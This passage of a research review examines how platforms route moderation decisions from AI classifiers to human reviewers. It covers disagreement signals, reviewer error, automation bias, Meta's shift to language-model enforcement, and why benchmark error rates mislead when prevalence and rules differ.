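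| Comments reviewed first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Original score nearest 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated score nearest 0.17 | 0.504 |
| Highest decision risk, from recalibrated scores | 0.505 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated score nearest 0.5 | 0.554 |

A platform could therefore make its escalation worse by improving its calibration. If it kept sending the posts scored nearest 0.5 to reviewers, it would do slightly worse than chance. To avoid this, it would have to start ranking posts by decision risk when it improved its calibration.

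To check whether this accident depended on the exact penalties, Yadav tried 15 combinations, with a miss weighted 2 to 10 times as heavily as a false alarm and three different penalties for a review. The model's uncertainty beat spread in all 12 combinations that weighted a miss at least three times as heavily. Spread won when a miss was weighted only twice as heavily, which makes sense because the two aims then select more similar comments. A model with a different pattern of miscalibration could produce a different result.

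### When sub-questions find contested posts

How well spread found disagreement depended on the sub-questions. With the three about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets, its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. The number of questions doesn't explain this, because any three of the six questions about types of toxicity gave an AUROC of at least 0.67.

The advantage disappeared on a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. On 7,599 of its comments, the spread across the same six questions had an AUROC of 0.52. The model still judged severity well, since its toxicity scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the dataset's severity scale. Yadav's explanation is that the questions describe kinds of toxicity, while people disagree about hate speech for other reasons. This is plausible but untested. A direct test would be to ask new questions, such as whether a comment dehumanises a group,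 and check whether the advantage returns.

Even on Civil Comments, the gain depended on the sample and the model. Yadav compared several models on 435 comments, half of them toxic:

| Model | AUROC for disagreement: own uncertainty | AUROC for disagreement: spread |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Perspective | 0.75 | 0.68 |
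| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.65 | 0.61 |

For the audited model, the advantage of spread shrank from 0.29 to 0.05. The three toxicity classifiers did better with their own uncertainty. Perspective and one version of Detoxify had an unfair advantage because they were trained on Civil Comments, but the other version of Detoxify was not. A platform that already runs a toxicity classifier should check whether its ordinary scores find contested posts before paying for extra questions.

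Yadav also argues, on weak evidence, that the cheap model is nearly as accurate as far more expensive ones. On 56 comments, the cheap model's AUROC for toxicity was 0.83. Fourteen general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, all scored higher, between 0.84 and 0.91, but only the best one's lead was statistically significant. That lead was nearly 0.08 and only just reached significance, so a test this small could easily miss a substantial gap. Yadav acknowledges that failing to find a difference does not prove the models are equal.

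### Training a model to predict disagreement

A platform with enough ratings can train a model to predict disagreement directly. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained a small language model to predict both the majority label and how much raters disagreed. They used comments from the Civil Comments dataset that had at least ten raters each, including about 316,000 comments for training.

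Their system sends a comment to a person if the model cannot rule out either "toxic" or "not toxic" at the chosen confidence level, or if the upper end of its estimate of human disagreement reaches a limit set by the moderators. A team with little time can raise the limit and review only the most contested comments.

Classifier uncertainty and human disagreement select fairly different comments. With a classifier trained only on majority labels, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.28 with human disagreement and could find at most about 45% of the contested comments. Uncertainty was more useful for finding mistakes, since the classifier had misclassified about 41% of the comments it selected. This supports Yadav's distinction with a different model, although both studies used Civil Comments.

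### A panel of prompted perspectives

In their study of escalation, Wawer and Chudziak looked for contested posts by having five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, a small general model, judge each post from a different point of view. The five prompts emphasised protection from harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy, or agent, returned a decision to keep or remove the post and a written justification.

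The researchers counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched, so a split always meant three against two. To compare the justifications, they used a separate model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then averaged the similarity over all ten pairs of agents and counted the reasons as similar if the average was at least 0.72.

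The researchers tested the method on 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, trying to find the quarter that people disagreed about most. Combining verdicts with reasons gave an AUROC of 0.72. The split in verdicts alone, measured by entropy, gave 0.66, and one agent's stated confidence gave 0.61. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement reached 0.73. The panel needed no such training, but the researchers used another 200 labelled comments to choose the similarity threshold.

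The agents needed different prompts, because when all five had the same one, the method did no better than measuring how much the justifications differed. Leaving out the agent focused on harm lowered F1 from 0.59 to 0.53. The method therefore measures how much a verdict depends on the viewpoints its designers chose. If a platform's prompts leave out a group's concerns, the platform could miss posts that divide that group from everyone else.

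The panel is also expensive to run because it needs five written answers per post. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, too many for a platform to send every split to a person, though splits might be rarer in ordinary traffic, which the sample did not represent. A platform would probably use a panel only on posts that a cheaper model had already picked out, so the panel would never see contested posts that the cheaper model passed with confidence.

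### Do similar reasons with opposed verdicts reveal a conflict of values?

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose routing posts by comparing agents' verdicts and the reasons behind them. When the verdicts split but the reasons are similar, the post goes to a person, because the disagreement may reflect a conflict of values, such as different weights given to free speech and protection from harm. When the reasons differ as well, the post may be ambiguous, so the system looks for more context. When the verdicts agree, the system normally acts on its own. High risk or a legal duty overrides these rules.

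The results give the idea little support. This table shows average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the 1,000 comments:

| Agents' verdicts | Similar reasons | Different reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.81 (127 comments) | 0.73 (635 comments) | 0.08 |
| Agreed | 0.59 (41 comments) | 0.34 (197 comments) | 0.25 |

People disagreed most about comments for which the agents gave similar reasons but split verdicts. However, similar reasons made about three times as much difference to human disagreement when the verdicts agreed as when they split, so they don't appear to be a special sign of conflict in split cases. One possible explanation is that comments on sensitive subjects lead all five agents to discuss the same features and also tend to divide people, whatever the agents decide.

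Only 41 comments had similar reasons and verdicts that agreed, so the size of that difference is uncertain. However, the pattern was the same in the researchers' earlier sample of 600 comments from the same corpus. In that sample, similar reasons went with a difference of 0.03 when verdicts split and 0.29 when they agreed.

Even a larger gap would not show why the agents disagree, because an unclear rule can produce the same pattern as a conflict of values. Two agents might both describe "This minister is a clown" as an insult to a politician and still disagree about whether the rule on insults covers politicians. *Disagreement as Data* (2026), which compared the reasoning of language models on material from education research, found that the models' disagreements exposed vague or overlapping categories in the coding instructions.

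Missing context is a third possible explanation. In one of Wawer and Chudziak's examples, a comment complains that "these people" are "destroying everything we built". The agents that focused on harm and community norms chose to remove it, while those that focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. Their verdicts fit a conflict of values, but nobody could tell from the comment who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method cannot determine which explanation is right, and that a model may write its justification to fit a verdict it has already reached.

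Trained reviewers could separate these explanations by judging the same posts three times: alone, with the thread, and with the thread and a clearer rule. If they agreed once they saw the thread, the post had lacked context. If they agreed only after seeing the clearer rule, the original rule had been unclear. Disagreement that remained after both steps would be much better evidence of a conflict of values. Until someone runs such a test, there is little basis for sending one kind of disagreement to a person and the other kind back for more context.

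### Learning to predict the model's errors

Bachar and colleagues focus on serious mistakes. They send a post to a human reviewer if a second model, a simple regression, estimates too low a probability that the first model's answer is correct. The regression uses the confidence written in the first model's output, that model's probabilities, and two flags.

The first model can answer "yes" or "no", or it can flag a post by answering that the evidence or the definition is inconclusive. A video with no transcript might lack evidence, while a case that the guidelines do not cover lacks a clear definition. Bachar and colleagues propose that posts without enough evidence go to senior reviewers and that posts with an unclear definition be used to improve the policy or retrain the model. After either of these answers, the system asks again and allows only "yes" or "no", but keeps the flag as an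 input.

This is an easy way to collect possible gaps in a policy, but the models gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases. Removing the flags raised costs, so the flags helped to predict errors. However, the researchers do not report checking whether the posts flagged for an unclear definition exposed a gap in the policy.

On the text dataset, which came from OpenAI, the second model predicted errors well. For GPT-4o mini, now an old model, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. The test included 135 errors among about 900 decisions. Bachar and colleagues set the price of a review at 64% of the price of an error and reported these costs:

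- $127 if the platform never escalated;
- $132 with the best simple rule, which sent 331 decisions to review according to the gap between the two most likely answers;
- $38 with the second model, which sent 148 decisions to review.

By these figures, simple escalation was slightly worse than none, and the second model reduced costs by 71% compared with the simple rule. But the researchers' formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors, then also subtracts its price from the cost of the review. The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how many errors each method caught and to recalculate the costs:

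| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Published cost | Cost with each caught error counted once | Same, if a review cost a tenth of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 | $127 |
| Simple rule | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $229 | about $61 |
| Second model | 148 | about 95 | $38 | about $127 | about $52 |

With this correction, the second model is still much better than the simple rule, but it saves nothing compared with never escalating. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewers have to find errors in at least 64% of the posts they read to cover the cost of reviewing. They found errors in about 64% of the posts chosen by the second model and 31% of those chosen by the simple rule. If reviews were much cheaper, as in the last column, both methods would save money and the gap between them would be small.

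Other cost figures in the study also need caution. In a longer version of the paper, Bachar and colleagues list relative costs for GPT-4o mini of 78, 38 and 178 when a review costs 40%, 64% and 90% as much as an error. With the same posts reviewed each time, a higher review price cannot lower the total, yet the listed cost falls from 78 to 38.

Results were mixed on a harder dataset of 1,500 short videos. By the published figures, the second model had the lowest cost for six of the nine models tested, tied with simpler rules for two and was slightly worse for one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, it cost more than never escalating, which cost $42. GPT-4o mini had the best published result, at $22, but this rises to about $56 if each caught error is counted once. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the second model also ranked errors less well than a simple signal (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.75).

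Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable content, and some of them also created the video dataset. They based the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave, which leaves out most of the harm to users. Counting that harm would make review worthwhile more often.

### Matching the signal to the aim

A platform can divide its review capacity if it wants both to catch serious errors and to have people decide contested posts. With time for 1,000 reviews a day, it might choose 800 posts by decision risk and 200 by predicted disagreement. It should measure results for the two groups separately. The number of errors corrected is a sensible measure for the 800, but many of the 200 have no agreed answer against which to count errors. Combining the two signals into one score would make it hard for staff to see how much time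 went to each aim, or to change the balance.

| Signal | Aim it serves | Data needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision risk from calibrated scores | Catching costly errors | Labelled posts for calibration, and agreed costs | Poor choices if the costs or the calibration are wrong |
| Model's own uncertainty | Catching costly errors, with some models | None beyond the scores | Reduced costs in Yadav's test only because of miscalibration |
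| Spread across sub-questions | Finding contested posts | Sub-questions that match the reasons people disagree | No better than guessing on a hate-speech dataset |
| Model trained to predict disagreement | Finding contested posts | Many posts with about ten or more ratings each | Inherits the views and mistakes of its raters |
| Panel of prompted perspectives | Finding contested posts | Five answers per post, and some ratings to set a threshold | Cannot distinguish a conflict of values from an unclear rule or missing context |
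| Second model that predicts errors | Catching costly errors | Several hundred to several thousand labelled decisions | Mixed results on videos, and no saving when reviews are expensive |
| Flags for missing evidence or an unclear definition | Choosing between closer review and a change to the policy | A prompt that allows these answers | Rare, with no published check of whether they are right |

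## What human reviewers do with disputed cases

Moderation records provide a partial test of the assumption that reviewers are right, because a second person sometimes looks at the same post and reverses the first decision.

### Five years of moderation logs on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community with the help of bots, and some communities publish logs of their moderators' actions. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected five years of these logs from 24 communities, containing about 4.3 million approvals and removals, 56% by humans and 44% by bots. The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. In one example, a bot removes a comment because it contains a word on the bot's list, a moderator restores it, and a second moderator removes it again.

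Disputed cases contained 13.5% of all actions. The researchers sorted them by who acted first and last:

| First and last to act | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|
| Bot, then human | 87.0% |
| Human, then human | 7.8% |
| Bot, then bot | 4.5% |
| Human, then bot | 0.7% |

In 93.5% of the disputed sequences where a bot acted first and a human second, the bot removed a comment and the human restored it straight afterwards. These reversals made up about 81% of all disputed sequences. But by the study's counts, at least 85% of the bots' actions were in cases that nobody disputed, so these figures do not mean that people restored most of what bots removed.

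Many of the reversed removals came from crude word lists. A racism filter removed a comment that jokingly used the word "europoor", and a filter for transgender topics caught the word "entrenched" because it contains "tren". Human review works well for such removals because any attentive reader can correct these mistakes. That success is much weaker evidence that reviewers would correct a modern language model's mistakes, which are usually less obvious.

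It is unclear how many of the disputes were between people. Cases with only human moderators contained 54% of the actions in disputed cases, yet only 7.8% of the sequences went from one human to another. If both figures described the same cases, the average dispute among humans would involve more than 27 actions on a single comment, which is hard to believe. The 87% may cover only some of the disputed cases.

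The reasons moderators recorded suggest which subjects cause disputes. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Rules about formatting and links caused few disputes, since anyone can check whether a title is too long.

In 11,587 cases where one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 37 to 65 days. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. But newer moderators may be reluctant to overrule longer-serving ones, and 51 days is a small difference in a group whose joining dates span 13 years. The researchers also found joining dates for only 60% of the human moderators.

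The study cannot show that the senior moderators were right, because it treats the last action on each comment as correct, even if a careless moderator took it. The 13.5% is therefore not an error rate. It also doesn't measure all disagreement, since a comment that only one moderator looked at counts as undisputed.

The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial. Paid reviewers who apply one detailed policy might disagree less often. The researchers discarded everything after November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the data contain little about moderators who work alongside language models.

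### Language models on the same comments

Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove 24,000 of the comments, 1,000 from each community. Half of the comments were disputed, and half of both the disputed and undisputed comments had ended in removal. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on an even mix.

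| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The best model did barely better than guessing on disputes between humans. The models did nearly as well on disputes that involved a bot as on undisputed human decisions. This fits the examples in which word lists made obvious mistakes.

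Even the best score in the table, 0.61, is poor. One reason is that the models received only the comment and the community's name, description and rules, while moderators could also read the thread. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole thread under review, so the comment itself might contain no reason for the decision. Bots can also remove comments because the account is new or unpopular, and the models had no information about accounts. This may explain why the models did so badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot.

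The researchers then measured how much the text of each comment helps to predict the final decision. They trained a small classifier on the comments and calculated

log₂(probability of the final decision, given the text) − log₂(probability of that decision without the text).

If half of all comments are removed and the classifier gives a removed comment a 90% chance of removal, the value is 0.85, so the text helps. If it gives that comment a 10% chance, the value is −2.3, so the text is misleading. Disputes between humans had lower values than undisputed human decisions, while disputes with a bot had higher ones.

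Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough for such cases and suggest sending these cases to several moderators or more experienced ones. Their evidence about better models is limited, because the classifier also read each comment without its thread. A current model given the whole conversation might do better.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Platforms rarely publish error rates for their reviewers. The nearest figure from Meta is the precision of its enforcement, which the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. These figures combine decisions by people and software, and they leave out violating posts that Meta missed.

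The people who check these decisions also make mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same sampled post, with a third to break a tie. Changes in how Meta trains labellers can alter its statistics. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. Labellers working before and after these changes would presumably have reached noticeably different totals on the same posts.

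Reviewers can also miss severe violations, even in a special internal review. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes one such case in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter to internal teams. The first review removed a different post, which insulted her, but left the threats up. Meta identified the threats and closed the account only after a second escalation. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

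Reviewer errors affect how useful escalation is. Suppose a platform escalates 1,000 posts and the model's decision is wrong on 150 of them.

| Reviewers | Model's errors corrected | Model's correct decisions reversed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 135 | 85 | 50 |

A 10% reviewer error rate removes two thirds of the gain. Most of the loss comes from reviewers reversing the model's 850 correct decisions, which far outnumber its wrong ones. The platform then needs 20 reviews for each net correction, instead of about 7.

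The true error rate on borderline posts could be higher than 10%. On posts like those Majumdar and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on, it may be unclear which reviewer made the error.

### The pull of a model's suggestion

The calculation assumes that reviewers judge each post independently of the model. Many review tools show them the model's label or score, which can influence their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. In fields such as aviation, this bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

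*Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderating conflicts between people of unequal power, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on an algorithm's suggestions and made decisions that closely matched its output.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) measured reviewers' behavior in more detail on a different task, checking labels that an AI system had given to tables of emissions data. People with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer wrong labels through. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how carefully people checked the next seven. Requiring people to supply a correction raised accuracy only slightly, from 66% to 68%. Moderators who judge threats may behave differently from people who check tables.

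Automation bias does not always lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model makes 150 errors on 1,000 posts, and reviewers who see its verdicts accept 40% of those errors and reverse only 2% of its 850 correct decisions. They correct 90 errors and introduce 17, for a net gain of 73 correct decisions. Reviewers with a 10% error rate who did not see the verdicts would gain only 50, but they would repeat 15 of the model's errors instead of 60. If those 60 errors mostly affect one dialect, review will leave the bias in place, and the platform may then use the approved decisions to train its next model.

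A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a model is therefore poor evidence that either is right. A platform can reduce the problem by asking for the reviewer's decision before showing the model's, though this may take more time than busy reviewers have. *Power Echoes* also cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment.

The content can harm reviewers. *HateBuffer* (2025) explores whether a tool can protect them by modifying the hate speech they read. This could help with obvious abuse, but on a borderline post the exact wording may decide the case, so reviewers would need a way to see the original.

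### Meta replaces much of its human review

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Accenture was one of the companies that had supplied moderators and that the new tools use large language models. According to Meta, the AI systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation in early tests as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

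In June, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, summarised a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the plans. They said that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. For some types of content, the share could exceed 90% by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reported.

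*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what employees told the Guardian in November. They said that the AI systems often remove acceptable posts and struggle with nuance, especially outside English. They described the remaining staff as "skeleton teams" and said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

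Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers were wrong on 10% of posts, the new systems would be wrong on 8.7%, a modest improvement.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on English posts and 100 on posts in other languages. An AI system that makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in other languages would make 720 + 150 = 870 mistakes, or 13% fewer overall. Employees who work on the other languages would see moderation get much worse while the average improved.

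Meta's public figures are inconclusive. Precision on Instagram was 87% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights, and about 92% at the end of June 2026. The rise is consistent with Meta's claim that its enforcement became more accurate. But Meta had also changed other parts of its enforcement, and the figures end five months before the employees' complaints appeared.

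Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently done better than current methods. This is a sensible procedure, but outsiders would need much more detail to judge the results:

- the number of false alarms and misses by the AI and by reviewers on the same posts, with margins of error;
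- how Meta chose the posts, and how many of them were borderline;
- who decided the correct answers, whether they knew which decision came from the AI, and how often they disagreed;
- separate results for each language and each part of the policy;
- how long the reviewers had for each post and how much context they saw.

A model that judges disputed cases better than a contractor who has a few seconds and can't see the thread might not do better than a specialist who can read the whole conversation.

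Meta says that people will still make the most complex decisions, including the final decision on appeals against account closures. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its case about the Instagram account, and many commenters said that no human seemed to have been involved in their own appeals. These comments do not show how common the problem is, because people who had lost an account were especially likely to write in and could not see who had handled their appeal. Meta could respond by publishing the share of appeals that a person decides.

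### The Oversight Board examines language models

The Board's co-chairs responded to the March announcement within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in less widely supported languages and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They called for independent oversight and regular audits, and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests across cultures and conflict zones.

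The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a study the Board began in October to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it could examine evidence that Meta has not published. It also asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how companies should design escalation to people, and how to audit the results. Other people will be able to check the Board's conclusions only if the final report includes enough of the data.

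CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, accepts in its response that language models could free human reviewers for more complex cases, but points to coded language as a continuing weakness. Its examples include a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A human reviewer who doesn't know the code would see only a drink, so escalation helps only if the post reaches someone who knows it.

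### When a single review is not enough

A second reviewer is most useful against lapses of attention. Suppose that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two people judge every post, and a third decides if they disagree. The final decision is wrong only if at least two of three reviewers would be wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

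The first two reviewers disagree on 18% of posts, so 1,000 posts take 2,180 reviews. In the earlier example, where the model was wrong on 150 of 1,000 posts, the net gain rises from 50 to 122.

The platform could instead use those 2,180 reviews to check 2,180 posts once each. If the model is wrong on 15% of them, the net gain is 109, slightly less than with double review. If it is wrong on 40%, single review gains 654, while double review of 1,000 posts gains 372. A platform with a large backlog of likely errors should therefore review more posts once each, and use double review where the model is usually right or where one mistake could be very harmful, as with the threats against the journalist.

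Adding reviewers barely changes the outcome for a post on which informed people are divided. If 55% of trained reviewers would remove it, a single reviewer removes it 55% of the time, and a panel of three, which costs more than twice as much, removes it 57% of the time.

A specialist is better when a case requires knowledge that ordinary reviewers lack. Three people who do not recognise the juice-box code will agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look reliable. The same can happen with dialect, local politics or a threat that makes sense only to someone who knows about an earlier dispute. Experience alone may not be enough, so a platform should choose specialists for their knowledge of the subject and check that they judge such posts more accurately than ordinary reviewers do.

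If specialists with the full context still disagree, the platform should look at the rule, because a new rule or penalty will apply to every later case, not just the disputed one. In the journalist's case, the Oversight Board found that reviewers needed a more detailed framework for deciding when a safety risk justifies permanently closing an account. Reviewers also had to choose between a permanent ban and the ordinary system of penalties, so the Board recommended adding a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating factors.

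Repeated corrections in the same direction also call for a change, even when reviewers agree. If moderators keep restoring comments that contain "entrenched", the community needs to fix the filter, because each review restores only one comment and the filter will remove the next one.

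## Why public benchmarks cannot set a platform's thresholds

To set its thresholds, a platform needs its model's error rates, calibrated scores and the number of posts in each score range. A public benchmark can supply the first two, but not for the platform's own posts and rules. It also cannot supply the number of the platform's posts in each range, which determines how much work reviewers get.

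### How rare violations change precision

Violations are much rarer on most platforms than in most benchmarks. On Safety-Flag, where half the items are harmful, Qwen2.5 32B had a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%. Suppose it kept both rates on a platform where 2.7% of posts violate the policy, the share that annotators found on Bluesky. For 10,000 posts, the results would be:

| | Half of posts violate | 2.7% of posts violate |
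|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 4,565 | 247 |
| Violating posts missed | 435 | 23 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 930 | 1,810 |
| All posts flagged | 5,495 | 2,057 |
| Precision | 83% | 12% |

The change is easiest to follow in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × recall / false-alarm rate.

The last fraction, 0.913 / 0.186, or about 4.9, describes the model and is the same in both columns. The odds that a post violates the policy are 1:1 in the benchmark but 1:36 on the platform, so the odds that a flag is right are 36 times lower on the platform. To keep its precision of 83% there, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

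Reviewers who read every flagged post would read 1.2 posts per violation in the benchmark and 8.3 on the platform. At Bluesky's volume of about 2,600 posts a minute, the model would flag 535 a minute. If each review took 30 seconds, about 270 people would have to be reviewing posts at any moment. A manager who relied on the benchmark's precision would plan for about 40 people to find the same number of violations.

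Some kinds of violation are even rarer. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), hate speech makes up 0.16% of Nigerian tweets but 31% of the posts in English hate-speech datasets. At Qwen's error rates, reviewers would read about 1.5 flagged posts to find each hateful one in such a dataset, and 128 on Nigerian Twitter.

Prevalence also changes the meaning of a calibrated score. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a balanced benchmark, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. On a platform with a prevalence of 2.7%, the same score means odds 36 times lower, or a probability of 0.10. Under Yadav's costs, posts with a probability between 0.10 and 0.50 should go to review, which corresponds to benchmark scores from 0.80 to 0.97. A platform that left the thresholds at 0.10 and 0.50 would automatically remove posts scored 0.80, although nine in ten of them are acceptable. A platform that knows its prevalence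 can correct for this, but only if its violating and acceptable posts resemble their counterparts in the benchmark.

The choice of model can change too. Hu compares models by the cost

(1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate,

where λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 2.7%, the formula gives these costs per 1,000 posts, counted in false alarms:

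| λ | Qwen2.5 32B | OLMo 2 7B | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 110 | 27 |
| 5 | 193 | 168 | 135 |
| 10 | 204 | 241 | 270 |

On the balanced benchmark, Qwen got 14% of items wrong and OLMo 32%. At this prevalence, however, OLMo's errors do less total harm than Qwen's until a miss is about seven times as harmful as a false alarm, even though OLMo misses more than half of the harmful content. Below that ratio, leaving every post up does less harm than using either model. Acting automatically on Qwen's verdicts is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 7.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

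### Error rates on cases chosen for difficulty

The false-alarm and miss rates would probably be different on the platform, but all these calculations assume they would stay the same. Safety-Flag's acceptable items include XSTest questions that researchers wrote to look unsafe, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary posts is probably lower than 18.6%.

The Bluesky benchmark makes it possible to see how far the rates can move. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same models with the same policy on random posts, on unlabelled posts similar to ones that Bluesky had labelled, and on posts that Bluesky had labelled. These are the results for Gemma 4, with false-alarm rates worked out from the published precision and recall:

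| Posts | Share unsafe | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | about 2.5% | 33% | 0.52 |
| Similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | about 16% | 12% | 0.81 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | about 74% | 3% | 0.92 |

The false-alarm rate rises down the table and the miss rate falls. An acceptable post that Bluesky's system had labelled is likely to look like a violation, so Gemma flagged most of these too. The violations that Bluesky had already found were probably the more obvious ones, so Gemma missed fewer of them. A platform that took both rates from the last row would expect far too many false alarms and far too few misses. The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so its miss rate is imprecise, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance.

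Choosing test cases for their difficulty changes the mix of posts, and testers can correct for this by weighting the cases only if they know how common each kind of post is in live traffic. Nobody knows how often a platform's users write each of HateCheck's 29 kinds of sentence, so testers cannot convert an error rate on HateCheck into one for the platform. If testers pick cases because a particular model failed on them, that model's error rate on the set is 100% by design, even if it gets only one live post in a thousand wrong.

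Benchmarks can also be too easy. Safety-Flag leaves out every ToxiGen statement that human raters scored 3 out of 5 for toxicity, because such statements have no clear label. A platform would most want to examine these statements when it sets a review band.

### Labels from another rulebook

Each benchmark's labels follow a particular policy, so a platform with different rules will count different verdicts as errors. One set of Bluesky posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and annotators judged none of them unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of these posts under its own list of harms and 4.5% under Bluesky's policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to a list of label names roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

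The developers of the guard model HaloGuard examined 1,420 of its apparent errors on an English benchmark (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). They report that a far larger share of the apparent misses than of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes, which they attribute to annotators with cautious rules tending to call borderline cases harmful. The developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but their explanation is plausible. If it is right, a platform with more permissive rules would see a higher miss rate on the benchmark than under its own policy.

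Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested what happens when the rules change. They took texts from public datasets, used a language model to merge some of them into longer texts that break several rules, and had three other models label the results. Humans decided the cases on which all three disagreed. In one part of the benchmark, models judge 2,000 texts under four short rulebooks for different settings: comments on a news livestream, chat during a video-game tournament, shopping reviews and discussion on a coding site. Anything a rulebook does not forbid is allowed. Only the shopping rules forbid insults in general, so "This minister is a clown" would break the rules there but not in the other three settings. A general toxicity score would be the same in all four, so no single threshold could suit them all.

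The models received the relevant rules in the prompt, but their results still varied widely. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the tournament rules. DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 ranged from 0.47 for the coding site to 0.76 for shopping. Dong and colleagues conclude that models often react to how toxic the words sound and ignore rules that permit them. Some published answers fit this conclusion. For example, GPT-4o mini flagged an insult under the news rules on the grounds that insults were not permitted, but those rules did permit them.

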